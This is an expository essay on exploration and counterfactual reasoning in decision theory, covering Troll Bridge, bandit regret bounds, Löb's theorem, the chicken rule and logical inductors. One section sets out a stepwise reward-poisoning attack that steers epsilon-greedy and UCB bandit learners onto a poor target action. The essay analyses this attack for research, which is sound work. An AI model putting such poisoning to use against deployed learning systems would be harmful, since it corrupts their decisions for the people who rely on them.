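An environment can punish an agent for exploring even if the agent never randomises. Appel considers an algorithm that systematically overestimates untried actions, and the same argument works for UCB1. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses even though staying has the higher average reward so far. If the first crossing earns 0, staying has the higher average from then on, so UCB1 crosses again only because of its exploration bonus, and each of those crossings also earns 0. After 10,000 rounds, UCB1 has crossed about 62 times and earned only about 31 less than it would have by always staying, which is well within its regret bound. But an agent that crossed every time because crossing had the highest average would have earned about 5,000 more. If the first crossing had earned 1, UCB1 would have crossed for that reason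 in nearly every round.

Other algorithms add to each action's expected reward an estimate of how much future reward the information would bring. Appel suggests a troll that blows up the bridge whenever this value of information is above a threshold. If the value is 0.8/n after n crossings and the threshold is 0.1, the agent stops after two failed crossings, because crossing then scores 0 + 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 from staying. Six more crossings would have brought the value down to the threshold and made the bridge safe. They would have lost only 3 in reward compared with staying, but the agent has no evidence that they would help.

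Appel's remaining target is an agent that occasionally forces itself to take neglected actions. *density zero exploration* describes such a scheme, due to Scott Garrabrant, for agents whose beliefs come from a simulated betting market. The share of exploration rounds goes to zero, but their total number grows without limit. These repeated tests are meant to bankrupt any trader who keeps betting that a good action will turn out badly. At Troll Bridge, however, the trader wins every such bet. Over a million rounds, an agent forced to cross with probability 1/t in round t loses only about 7 units of utility through failed crossings, but another 500,000 by never crossing deliberately.

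### Whether Thompson sampling explores

Appel thought that Thompson sampling might be the one exception, because it has no separate exploration behaviour for a troll to target. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.2 to crossing always earning 1, and 0.8 to it always earning 0. On average, it stays for four rounds before it samples the first hypothesis and crosses. The original troll leaves the bridge alone because this is how the agent ordinarily chooses. The crossing earns 1, the agent becomes certain that crossing always does, and its total regret is about 2.

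A commenter on the essay objected that Thompson sampling is also vulnerable because it still randomises, even though what it randomises is its beliefs about the world. Appel answered that the problem requires two distinct causes of crossing: believing that crossing is best and being on an exploration step. Thompson sampling has no such split. But Appel conceded that one could design a troll that blows up the bridge whenever crossing is not the agent's highest-ranked action.

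In the example, the agent initially expects 0.2 from crossing and 0.5 from staying. With this new troll, its first crossing fails, which rules out the favourable hypothesis, so the agent stays forever. An agent that initially gave that hypothesis a probability of 0.6 would have ranked crossing highest and succeeded at once.

The commenter's objection suggests a harsher troll, which blows up the bridge whenever a different random draw would have made the agent stay. That troll also defeats the agent with the 0.6 belief. So Appel's original claim holds for a troll that looks for a designated exploration step, but not for one that defines exploration more broadly.

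### What the environment knows when it sets the reward

The regret guarantees that apply depend on how much the environment can observe before it sets the reward. If it sets every round's rewards in advance, it cannot penalise exploration, and the standard bounds hold.

Slivkins defines an adaptive adversary as one that responds to the agent's past actions. If it also knows the algorithm, it can work out the agent's current action probabilities, but not the outcome of the current random choice. Plaut and colleagues state explicitly that, for their own result, the adversary may use the outcomes of earlier random choices but not of the current one. Under that condition, Hedge, the standard algorithm that weights policies by their past performance, keeps its ordinary regret sublinear.

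The coin has to be unpredictable for this to work. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) that an adversary can force a regret of at least n/2 over n rounds on any deterministic algorithm. With two actions, the adversary assigns a reward of 0 to the action the agent is about to take and 1 to the other. The agent earns nothing, while the rewards of the two actions add up to n over all rounds, so one of them offered at least n/2. A randomising agent avoids this because the adversary can't be sure which action it will take.

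If the adversary sees the algorithm's random choice before setting the rewards, randomising no longer hides that choice. The adversary can use the same strategy against any algorithm, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, even for ordinary regret.

| What the environment knows when it sets the reward | Ordinary regret | Regret against the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the agent | Order √T is possible | Order √T is possible, against the best single action |
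| Past actions and current action probabilities | Order √T is possible | Can be linear |
| The outcome of the current coin toss | Can be linear | Can be linear |

Troll Bridge shows the difference between the last two rows. Suppose the troll sees only the agent's probability of crossing, and blows up the bridge whenever it is below 1/2. For the wary learner the bridge is unsafe in every round, so crossing would have earned nothing on the recorded rewards. Its ordinary regret is only 0.025 a round, which goes to zero as ε does. The guarantee still holds, but as in Newcomb's problem, it doesn't count the loss of 0.5 a round from never crossing deliberately. With the original troll, which sees the coin, the bridge is safe in the 90% of rounds when the agent doesn't explore. Crossing every time would have earned 0.9 a round on the recorded rewards, so even the wary learner's ordinary regret is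 0.425 a round.

### Attackers who spoil only the trials

An environment may be able to recognise exploration from the agent's action alone, without seeing the random draw behind it. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees each action and its reward and can change the reward before the agent receives it. The attacker wants the agent to settle on a poor target action, such as a particular news article or medical treatment.

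Against epsilon-greedy, the attack goes like this:

1. Whenever the agent takes a non-target action, lower the reward just enough to keep that action's average a safe margin below the target's.
2. The target now looks best, so the agent takes it in every round in which it isn't exploring.
3. From then on, any other action must be an exploration step, and the attacker needs to alter rewards only in those rounds.

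If the agent explores with a probability proportional to 1/t, the attacker's total change to the rewards grows only with log T. The attacker doesn't need to know the true mean rewards or the exploration schedule. Jun and colleagues give a similar attack on UCB, where the total change also grows logarithmically.

Low regret lets these attacks succeed with little total change to the rewards. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proves this with two environments. In both, action 1 gives a reward of 1/4. Action 2 gives 1/8 in one environment and 3/8 in the other. Suppose an agent has a regret of at most 100 over 10,000 rounds in the environment where action 1 is better. It can then take action 2 at most 800 times there. In the other environment, an attacker lowers action 2's reward from 3/8 to 1/8 each time the agent takes it. The agent sees the same rewards as in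 the first environment, so it again takes action 2 at most 800 times. The attacker changes the rewards by at most 200 in total, and the agent loses at least 1,150 by taking the worse action in at least 9,200 rounds.

Guarantees are still possible if the attacker's changes to the rewards add up to at most a budget C. The regret bound then depends heavily on whether the attacker sees the agent's action before changing the rewards. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) cites an algorithm with regret of order KC + (log T)² against an attacker who must act before the agent chooses, even if the agent doesn't know C. For an attacker who sees the action first, *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves a bound of order (K/Δ) log T + KC if the agent knows C, and √(KT) + KC² if it doesn't.

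With two actions, a gap of 0.5, a million rounds and a budget of 100, these bounds are about 390, 255 and 21,000, ignoring constants and some logarithms. For an agent that doesn't know the budget, hiding its action until the reward is fixed lowers the bound by a factor of more than 50. But none of these results helps against a troll that can penalise every exploratory crossing, however many the agent makes.

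### Scheduled exploration

*Predictable Exploration* points out that random exploration shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably, and considers exploring on a predictable schedule instead. For example, the agent might cross in every hundredth round, whatever its estimates. If the troll sees only probabilities, this works immediately, because the agent crosses with probability 1 in round 100 and the bridge holds. It doesn't help against a troll that recognises exploration steps, since round 100 is still one of them.

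Another problem with an exploration schedule is that an opponent who knows it can prepare for each trial. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates predictably encourages the other player to defect. The essay therefore suggests exploring over policies that respond to the other player, for example by cooperating slightly more often than the agent expects the other player to. The agent also must not be able to predict its own exploration too well, or it will have no good way to estimate what its other actions would lead to.

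Scheduling experiments for particular rounds solves one problem that coin tosses don't. In *stuck exploration*, an agent stranded in a desert gets a lift to town only if a perfect predictor expects it to pay on arrival. If the agent decides to experiment with not paying the next time it is in town, it never gets there, so the experiment stays pending and the agent is stranded in every round. An experiment scheduled for one round lapses when that round ends.

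### Better starting estimates and separate records

The confident learner did well because of its high initial estimate, so a designer might start every agent with one. Suppose the agent knows that staying earns 0.5 and treats its initial estimate as w imaginary crossings that each earned 1. While it prefers crossing, it crosses deliberately 18 times for every exploratory crossing. It gets stuck if its failures ever equal its successes, including the imaginary ones, which happens with probability (1/18)^w. This is 5.6% for w = 1 and about one in 1.9 million for w = 5.

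If the bridge collapses every time, an agent with w = 5 gives up after five failed crossings, having lost 2.5. This remedy loses little when failed trials do no lasting harm, but it is dangerous when they might. It also fails against UCB-style trolls that define exploring more broadly, for example by counting a crossing as exploratory until the agent has seen real successes.

Keeping separate estimates for deliberate and exploratory choices prevents failed experiments from lowering the estimate for a deliberate crossing. Bareinboim and colleagues do something similar in the casino. They interrupt the player just before the choice, record the intended machine, and keep a separate estimate for each pair of intended and actual machines. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, regret was about 150 for ordinary Thompson sampling and 11 for a version that used the intention as context. It was 0.9 for a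 third version that also started from records of what players win when they follow their inclination. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these records only provide estimates for choices that follow the inclination, so the agent still has to learn what happens when it goes against it.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) extends the idea to MDPs by adding the intended action to the state. In its experiments, a standard optimistic algorithm had linear regret, while the version that accounted for intentions had sublinear regret.

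Separate estimates are not enough for the wary learner. It would have an estimate of 0 for crossing when it intends to stay, and no data on crossing when it intends to cross, because it never intends to. The casino's players don't have this problem, since the lights and drinks keep changing which machine attracts them. Combining the two remedies works better. If the agent starts with a high estimate for deliberate crossings only, it crosses, earns 1 and keeps crossing, and failed experiments can no longer make it stop. It can also see from its records that exploring at the bridge earns less, and stop exploring there, which recovers the remaining 0.075 a round.

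### Whether the problem is unfair

Appel concludes that Troll Bridge is probably just an unfair environment. An agent learns what causes what through randomised trials, and the troll targets that ability. One can also tune the troll to defeat most methods of exploring. Appel argues that if good performance requires some assumption, nobody should demand optimal behaviour in an environment that violates it. People might do no better against a troll that blew up the bridge whenever they felt like trying something unusual to see what would happen.

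In the essay *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski defends the learner on different grounds, arguing that a learner whose every crossing fails is right to stop, just like someone who gets burned every time they put a hand in the fire. Demski adds that the failure isn't inevitable, because a learner with a high enough prior expectation starts out crossing and continues. Demski therefore doesn't consider the learner's version a true Troll Bridge, in which an agent becomes certain that crossing is bad whatever its prior.

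A troll that penalises any crossing not justified by a history of successful crossings would make the learner's failure inevitable. No agent can build that history, because even the first success would require it. Demski finds this version uninteresting too, since it merely torments the agent.

A learner that gives up on crossing has different regret with these two trolls. With the troll that demands a history, always crossing earns 0, so staying is the best policy and the learner has almost no regret. With the original troll, deliberate crossing earns 1, so the learner has a regret of 0.5 a round. Demski is right that it has not reasoned badly given what it has seen, but a different starting estimate would have avoided this regret.

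Appel's objection is a good reason not to rank learning algorithms by how they do at Troll Bridge. It matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on a regret bound, because a casino or an attacker may profit from being unfair.

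## Checking whether the agent reasons about its own choice

The learners at Troll Bridge judged crossing only by the rewards they had seen. An agent that can also reason about its own program might work out what it will do, but it still has to estimate what would happen if it did something else. Those estimates can be wrong in a way that more thinking doesn't correct. The usual remedy is to force the agent to try every action now and then. Sam Eisenstat's original Troll Bridge problem shows how that remedy can fail.

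### Taking five dollars instead of ten

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use this "five-and-ten" problem to show how self-knowledge can lead to the wrong choice. Their agent knows its own source code and the code of its environment, which simply pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent works as follows:

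1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y".
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though one would expect the search to find no such proof and the agent to take the ten.

Part of the reason is that formal logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. An agent that has proved it won't take the ten can therefore prove both "if I take the ten, I get nothing" and "if I take the ten, I get a million dollars". Probabilities have the same problem. Calculating the expected reward given an action requires dividing by the probability of that action, so if the agent is certain it won't take the action, the calculation divides zero by zero.

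The other part is Löb's theorem, which explains how the agent comes to prove such a thing about itself. The theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs and proofs. If PA can prove that P is true provided that PA proves P, then PA can prove P. In symbols, with □P for "PA proves P":

□(□P → P) → □P

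By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. If P is a contradiction, for example, this sentence amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists what Löb's theorem requires besides self-referential sentences: anything that follows from provable statements is provable, a provable statement is provably provable, and every theorem counts as provable. The proof starts from the assumption that PA proves "if P is provable, then P", and uses a sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".

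1. If S is provable, then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too, because the two are equivalent.
2. If S is provable, it is also provable that S is provable. Combined with step 1, this makes P provable.
3. By the assumption, P is then true. So if S is provable, then P.
4. Step 3 is S itself, so S now has a proof.
5. Since S is provable, P follows by step 3.

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If PA proves P, the agent eventually finds the proof and takes the five. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, and the agent takes the five.

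Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid. The agent rejects the ten because it has proved that "if it takes the ten it gets 0", but that statement is true only because the agent rejects the ten. Since the agent never takes the ten, it never observes anything that would correct its estimate of what the ten is worth.

The example is slightly rigged, because a proof can only ever make this agent take the five. An agent that accepts the shortest proof about both payoffs would take the ten, since the correct proof is very short. But replacing the environment with a more complicated program that behaves the same way can make the spurious proof the shortest.

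Adding some uncertainty often doesn't help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. Another agent might almost always take the left path, and go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly, because a damaged agent would do other harmful things too. If it goes left for that reason, it has not considered where the right path leads.

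### From the chicken rule to random exploration

One remedy is the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it will not take an action takes that action immediately. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes this as a willingness to defy a proof about one's own action.

The chicken rule blocks the spurious proof. Suppose again that PA proves P, and therefore that taking the ten pays 0. PA can also prove from the environment's code that taking the ten pays 10. Both can hold only if the agent doesn't take the ten, so PA proves that it doesn't. The rule then makes the agent take the ten, and it gets 10. A proof of P would therefore make P false, so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

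If PA is consistent, the agent never uses the rule, because a proof that it won't take an action would lead to a contradiction. But the agent can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't rule out that it will use the rule, and the Troll Bridge problem depends on this.

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski connects the chicken rule to epsilon-exploration through two intermediate rules:

| Rule | The agent takes an action if |
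|---|---|
| Chicken rule | it has proved that it will not take the action |
| Probabilistic chicken rule | it gives the action probability 0 |
| Epsilon-chicken | it gives the action a probability below ε |
| Epsilon-exploration | a random draw with probability ε selects the action |

The first two rules are equivalent for an agent that gives probability 0 to exactly those statements it can refute. Epsilon-chicken extends the rule to actions that are merely unlikely, since the agent has little experience of them. Epsilon-exploration replaces the agent's own uncertainty with an outside source of randomness. The chicken rule and exploration also have similar purposes, since the rule lets the agent reason consistently about every action and exploration gives it data about every action.

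Unlikely actions need this treatment because estimates about them are poor. *Musings on Exploration* cites a theorem under which the error in a conditional estimate grows as the condition becomes less likely. The estimate is a fraction whose denominator is the action's probability, so an error of 0.001 in the numerator changes the estimate by 0.002 if the action has probability 1/2, but by 1 if it has probability 1/1,000.

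Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Even unpredictable exploration can mislead the agent. Suppose a job applicant wants to work as a security guard, and the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. Stealing as a rare experiment may benefit the applicant, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may overlook a single lapse, but an applicant with a regular habit of stealing would not be hired.

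### The proof at the bridge

In the version for an agent that reasons by proof, staying earns 0 and crossing normally earns 10. If Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge and crossing earns −10. The agent looks for proofs of what each action would earn and takes the action with the highest provable reward. If it finds no proofs, it stays.

This agent has a chicken rule built in. If PA proved that the agent would not cross, PA could also prove that crossing earns 10, and the agent would cross.

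Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Eisenstat's argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. According to its code, the agent crosses only if PA has proved that crossing earns 10, or that it earns 0.
4. Crossing can't earn two different amounts, so PA also proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. From this, PA can prove that crossing earns 10. It can check in the agent's code that such a proof makes the agent cross, so it also proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent.
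6. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. Steps 2 to 6 show that X is true if PA proves X. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.
8. The agent finds this proof, along with a proof that staying earns 0, and stays.

Demski's write-up makes the two suppositions in the opposite order and applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter objected that this step is invalid in general. The argument above discharges both suppositions before applying the theorem.

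Another objection is that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as not crossing when it finds no proofs. Demski replies that one can adapt the troll to the agent. If the agent instead crosses by default, the troll can also blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses for lack of a proof.

Staying is understandable for this agent, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which the agent can't prove, and it has no way to weigh risks. Demski objects instead to how the agent reasons. It is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it should be unsure, and it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

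### An agent that could weigh the risk

An agent that uses probabilities should do better, since it can decide that a small risk is worth taking. Demski's second agent gives probability 1 to everything provable and 0 to everything refutable, and follows these rules:

1. If crossing has probability 0, cross.
2. If staying has probability 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected reward, and stay if they are equal.

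The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of rule 1. Suppose PA proves that crossing earns −10, and suppose the agent crosses. It can't have crossed because of rule 3, since it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It must have crossed because of rule 1, so the bridge blows up and the agent gets −10. The statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" is therefore true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem it is provable, so the agent stays.

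The argument doesn't depend on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001, the agent would still refuse to cross. An agent that weighed the risk would then cross unless it thought the chance of an explosion was above 99.99999%. Even with the full penalty of 10, it would cross if it thought that chance was below one half.

If an agent refuses an action that might do harm, designers can make the possible harm much smaller and see whether it still refuses. An agent that weighs risks will accept the action once the harm is small enough, while one that relies on this kind of proof will keep refusing.

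A policy that always crosses, regardless of the proofs, would earn 10 here because it lacks rule 1, which triggers the troll. The agent's regret relative to that policy is 10 in every round.

### Adding exploration

An agent cannot find out that the bridge is safe by occasionally crossing at random, because the troll punishes crossing for any reason other than that crossing is a good idea. A random draw is such a reason, so the troll blows up the bridge on exploration steps, and also if PA is inconsistent.

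The agent now plays many rounds. With a small probability it explores, by tossing a coin between crossing and staying, and otherwise it follows the three rules above, except that it breaks ties at random. Its reasoning about any one round is nearly the same as before:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing earns −10 in this round, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent can also prove that staying earns 0, so it didn't cross for the sake of a higher expected reward.
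3. It must have crossed either because it was exploring or because crossing had probability 0, which would mean that PA is inconsistent.
4. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing does earn −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that crossing earns −10.

The confident learner of the previous section kept crossing because it started with a high estimate. A high estimate doesn't keep this agent crossing, because the proof overrides it. Its exploratory crossings then all fail, consistent with the proof's conclusion.

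### Probabilities from a betting market

These agents know every logical consequence of their beliefs, which no real program can. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable alternative that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time.

The logical inductor works like a stock market. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its current price is the inductor's probability for the statement. A separate process slowly proves theorems. Roughly, a market is a logical inductor if no trader using an efficient strategy and risking only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

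Many useful properties follow from this condition. For example, the price of a share can't swing between 40 and 60 cents forever, because a trader could make unlimited profits by buying at 40 and selling at 60. The inductor also learns to assign about 10% probability to the claim that a remote digit of π is a 7, long before it can compute the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the inductor is not a decision-making algorithm, and that its guarantees either hold only in the limit or have poor bounds on how long they take to hold.

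The obvious way to build an agent from an inductor is to have it take the action with the highest expected reward, conditional on taking that action. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that such an agent can fail the five-and-ten problem forever. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money, enough to set the prices, and bets that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields less. The agent then takes the five. The first bet was accurate, and the second is void because the agent didn't take the ten, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in the next round. A dogmatic prior keeps AIXI on a foolish policy in much the same way.

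Epsilon-chicken exploration fixes this. When the agent takes the ten because the probability of doing so has fallen below ε, the trader's second bet is no longer void, and the trader loses money. In the long run, the agent takes the ten in all but about a fraction ε of rounds. With ε at 0.01, this costs it about 5 cents a round.

The fix has its own problems, even without a troll. Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a similarly powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. The opponent can't predict when the agent will explore, so if both are cooperating, an exploratory defection earns more than cooperation. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect it, and both end up worse off than if they had kept cooperating.

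A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggested that an agent could do most of its exploring outside its own lifetime. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 could simulate an agent with a brain of size 10^999 facing the same problem and learn from the simulated agent's experiments. Appel agreed that the agent could learn faster this way, but noted that the standard rule still makes it explore infinitely often.

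### A long record of safe crossings

According to Demski, an exploring agent built on a logical inductor may cross the bridge for a long time, earning 10 each round, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing.

The successful crossings don't refute the proof, because such a proof can only cover rounds late enough for the agent to have found it, and in those rounds the agent crosses only when it explores. Such an agent could have an excellent record up to some round and linear regret afterwards. In the log, the designer would see the agent give up an action that had never failed when the agent chose it deliberately.

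Demski leaves out the proof for this case, and it is open to doubt. Paul Christiano questioned an earlier version, from *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, and suggested working out what happens if a trader with 90% of the initial money wants to cross. Demski answered that if prices jump to a dollar as soon as a statement has a proof, that trader would be ruined as soon as a proof that crossing is bad appeared. If prices rise quickly but not instantly, the trader might survive long enough to block the argument.

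The disagreement is about whether a proof that crossing is bad would make the agent stop crossing. Löb's theorem applies only if it would, because if the agent might still cross despite the proof, the proof would not make its own conclusion true.

Appel examined this step for the inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues, using the learner's payoffs (1 for crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion). Each trader in that inductor has a budget that limits its possible losses. Once a statement has a proof, nobody can lose by betting on it, so the budget no longer limits such bets. A trader can wait for the proof to appear and then buy as many shares as it can name, outweighing all the other traders. The agent then believes the proof, so the Löbian argument appears to work.

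### Limiting the size of bets

Appel therefore modified the inductor so that a trader's remaining budget also limits how many shares it can trade at once, even if the bet looks riskless. A rich enough trader can then resist the others after a proof appears. Appel adds such a trader, the "enforcer", which works as follows:

1. It waits until the estimated value of staying remains within 0.005 of 0.5.
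2. From then on, it buys shares in a successful crossing whenever their price, given that the agent crosses, falls below 51 cents.
3. It is prepared to spend its whole budget to keep the price above 50.5 cents.

As long as the enforcer can do this, the agent estimates crossing at more than 0.505 and staying at less, so it crosses. It would keep crossing even if a proof that crossing is bad appeared. The Löbian argument therefore fails, and no such proof appears.

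The enforcer also has to avoid running out of money. It pays at most 51 cents per share, and each share is worth a dollar unless the agent crossed on an exploration step. If the agent explores in 1% of rounds and crosses in half of those, the enforcer gains more than 48 cents per share on average, and the traders who bet against it lose as much.

Appel didn't prove that these traders can never become rich enough to outbid the enforcer. The argument relies on a conjecture, similar to the "gambler's ruin" theorems, that a gambler playing at unfavourable odds against a sufficiently richer opponent will very probably never catch up. Appel was extremely confident of this but did not know the exact result needed.

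The argument also assumes that news about the crossings arrives in an unbiased order, or in one that favours crossing. If proofs of explosions arrived much sooner than proofs of successful crossings, the enforcer could run out of money. As a further simplification, the argument treats each round's reward as completely uncertain until a proof of it appears. Strictly speaking, the result is no longer a logical inductor, because traders who increase their bets very quickly can exploit it. But Appel argues that all the good properties proved in the 2016 paper still hold.

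The enforcer resembles the confident learner's high starting estimate. If the bridge collapsed every time, the enforcer would keep losing its bets and eventually go broke, and the agent could stop crossing. So Appel's change seems to turn the problem back into the learner's version, where starting beliefs decide whether the agent crosses. This improves on an agent that refuses to cross whatever it initially believes, but the designer has to include the right trader from the start. Appel calls the construction hacky and expects a proper solution not to need exploration steps.

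Demski raises another reservation in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. An inductor that responds more weakly to proofs is easier to exploit through bets, so by the usual standards of good reasoning it should respond more strongly. But that would bring back the failure at the bridge, and Demski would like a principled reason for keeping the weaker response.

### Whether the agent is wrong to stay

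Some readers of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane. One argued roughly that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. This is a reasonable defence of the agent that relies only on proofs, and Demski came close to accepting it. It doesn't work for the probabilistic agent, which could cross as a calculated risk without having proved anything about its consistency.

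Others thought that the agent should ask what crossing would cause, rather than what crossing is evidence of. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should indeed expect an explosion, because crossing is evidence that something has gone wrong. Demski compares the agent's reasoning with the Smoking Lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking, because smoking is a sign of the lesion. The agent at the bridge likewise treats crossing as a sign that something is wrong with it.

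In Demski's chess example of this mistake, a player notices that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so the move must be bad. In the discussion, Demski conceded that a foolish-looking move can be good evidence that more mistakes will follow. The reasoning is circular only if the move looks foolish because of the mistakes the player expects to follow it.

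A third view is that no agent should have to pass this test. Appel similarly considers the learner's version unfair. By Demski's standard, the troll should punish only reasons that supporters of the agent's decision theory would themselves call bad. A troll that punished everyone who disagreed with a proof would fail this standard, since it would assume that proofs are the right way to judge actions.

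The probabilistic version gives the best reason to blame the way the agent estimates what would happen if it acted differently (its counterfactuals). Caution doesn't explain giving up a reward of 10 to avoid a possible loss of 0.000001. But finding the fault doesn't provide a better way to make those estimates. Simply dropping the chicken rule would bring back spurious proofs, which Demski considers a much more common problem than trolls.

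### Proposals for a replacement

One commenter proposed that the agent stop thinking when a line of thought looks harmful, or return to its earlier beliefs. Demski replied that the Löbian proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its beliefs had become reliable. An agent that returns to its earlier beliefs also has to avoid repeating the same reasoning, and avoiding it may reveal what the agent was supposed to forget.

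In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes that the agent keep two sets of estimates. Proofs change the conditional estimates, as before. The counterfactual estimates determine the action. They have to match what happens when the agent takes that action, but a proof alone doesn't change them. Suppose both sets give 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If the agent had a proof that crossing earns −10, its conditional estimate for crossing would drop, but its counterfactual estimate would stay at 10. It would cross anyway and earn 10. Such a proof would therefore not make its conclusion true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and the two estimates stay equal.

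Demski argues separately that an agent whose counterfactual and conditional estimates differ will accept bets that lose money whatever happens, so the two estimates need to agree in practice. The difficulty is finding rules that make them agree after enough experience without forcing them to agree in hypothetical cases, and Demski had not constructed such rules. In the simplest version of the proposal, the agent explores only when it expects the information to be worth the risk, as in the rule Appel proposed for environments with traps.

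Using a weaker notion of belief is another way to avoid the problem. In the discussion of *Musings on Exploration*, Demski reports Eisenstat's observation that Löb's theorem fails if "PA proves P" becomes "P has a probability of at least 0.95". The first of the three rules behind the theorem then no longer holds, because if A and "if A, then B" each have a probability of 0.95, B may have a probability of only 0.90. This doesn't help the probabilistic agent at the bridge, which gives every provable statement a probability of 1.

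*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* changes the logic itself. Standard logics of knowledge include the rule that whatever an agent knows is true. If the logic also allows self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem lets the agent prove every statement, including contradictions. The paper presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid this.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies whether agents keep their properties over time, for example when they can modify themselves. Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for agents that had to prove their actions would meet some standard. Following an observation by Stuart Armstrong, the paper notes that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and it sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. This problem differs from Troll Bridge, where using probabilities was not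 enough.

Appel expects an agent that can rewrite itself to remove its exploration steps, because each one appears to lower its expected reward. Demski doubts this, since an agent that recognised how much its estimates depended on exploration would have a reason to keep exploring. An agent might even keep the chicken rule in general but decide not to use it at a troll's bridge. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) instead requires an agent to keep testing every hypothesis that it can compute efficiently, and to follow those that correctly predict high rewards ("Choosing another standard when low regret is impossible").

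## Choosing another standard when low regret is impossible

An agent can earn as much as possible and still have linear regret. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, which Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer describe in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, the agent chooses between two options in every round. The first pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option when run on this same problem, and 0 otherwise.

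An agent that doesn't randomise falls 1/2 short of each round's better option. If it picks the first option, it earns 1/2 while the second is worth 1. If it picks the second, it earns 0 while the first is worth 1/2.

Ordinary regret, measured against the best single option, ranks deterministic agents oddly:

| Agent | Reward per round | Ordinary regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first option | 1/2 | 1/2 |
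| Alternates between the two | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Always takes the second option | 0 | 1/2 |

No deterministic agent can get this regret below 1/4. The alternating agent reaches that minimum, but the agent that always takes the sure 1/2 earns twice as much despite having twice the regret.

An agent that knows every consequence of its own program also fails on this problem. If it knows that it will pick the first option, it knows that the second is worth more and picks the second, which contradicts what it knew. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer therefore want a standard that an agent with limited computing power can meet, even when the environment contains a copy of the agent.

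### What an independent coin changes

Independent randomisation means choosing at random in a way that is statistically independent of how the environment assigns rewards. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld explains that the environment may also toss a coin, but it has to be a different coin from the agent's.

Suppose the agent picks the first option with probability q. The environment's run of the program then also picks it with probability q, so the second option is worth q on average. At q = 1/2, both options are worth 1/2 and ordinary regret is zero on average. With such a coin, standard algorithms can make regret per round vanish relative to any fixed hypothesis about what to do. (The agent still falls 1/4 short of each round's better option, on average.)

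But the agent earns the most at q = 3/4, not q = 1/2. Its average reward is q/2 + (1 − q)q, which peaks there at 0.5625. The second option is then worth 0.75, so the agent's regret is 0.1875 a round. Moving to q = 1/2 removes that regret but lowers the agent's reward by 0.0625 a round.

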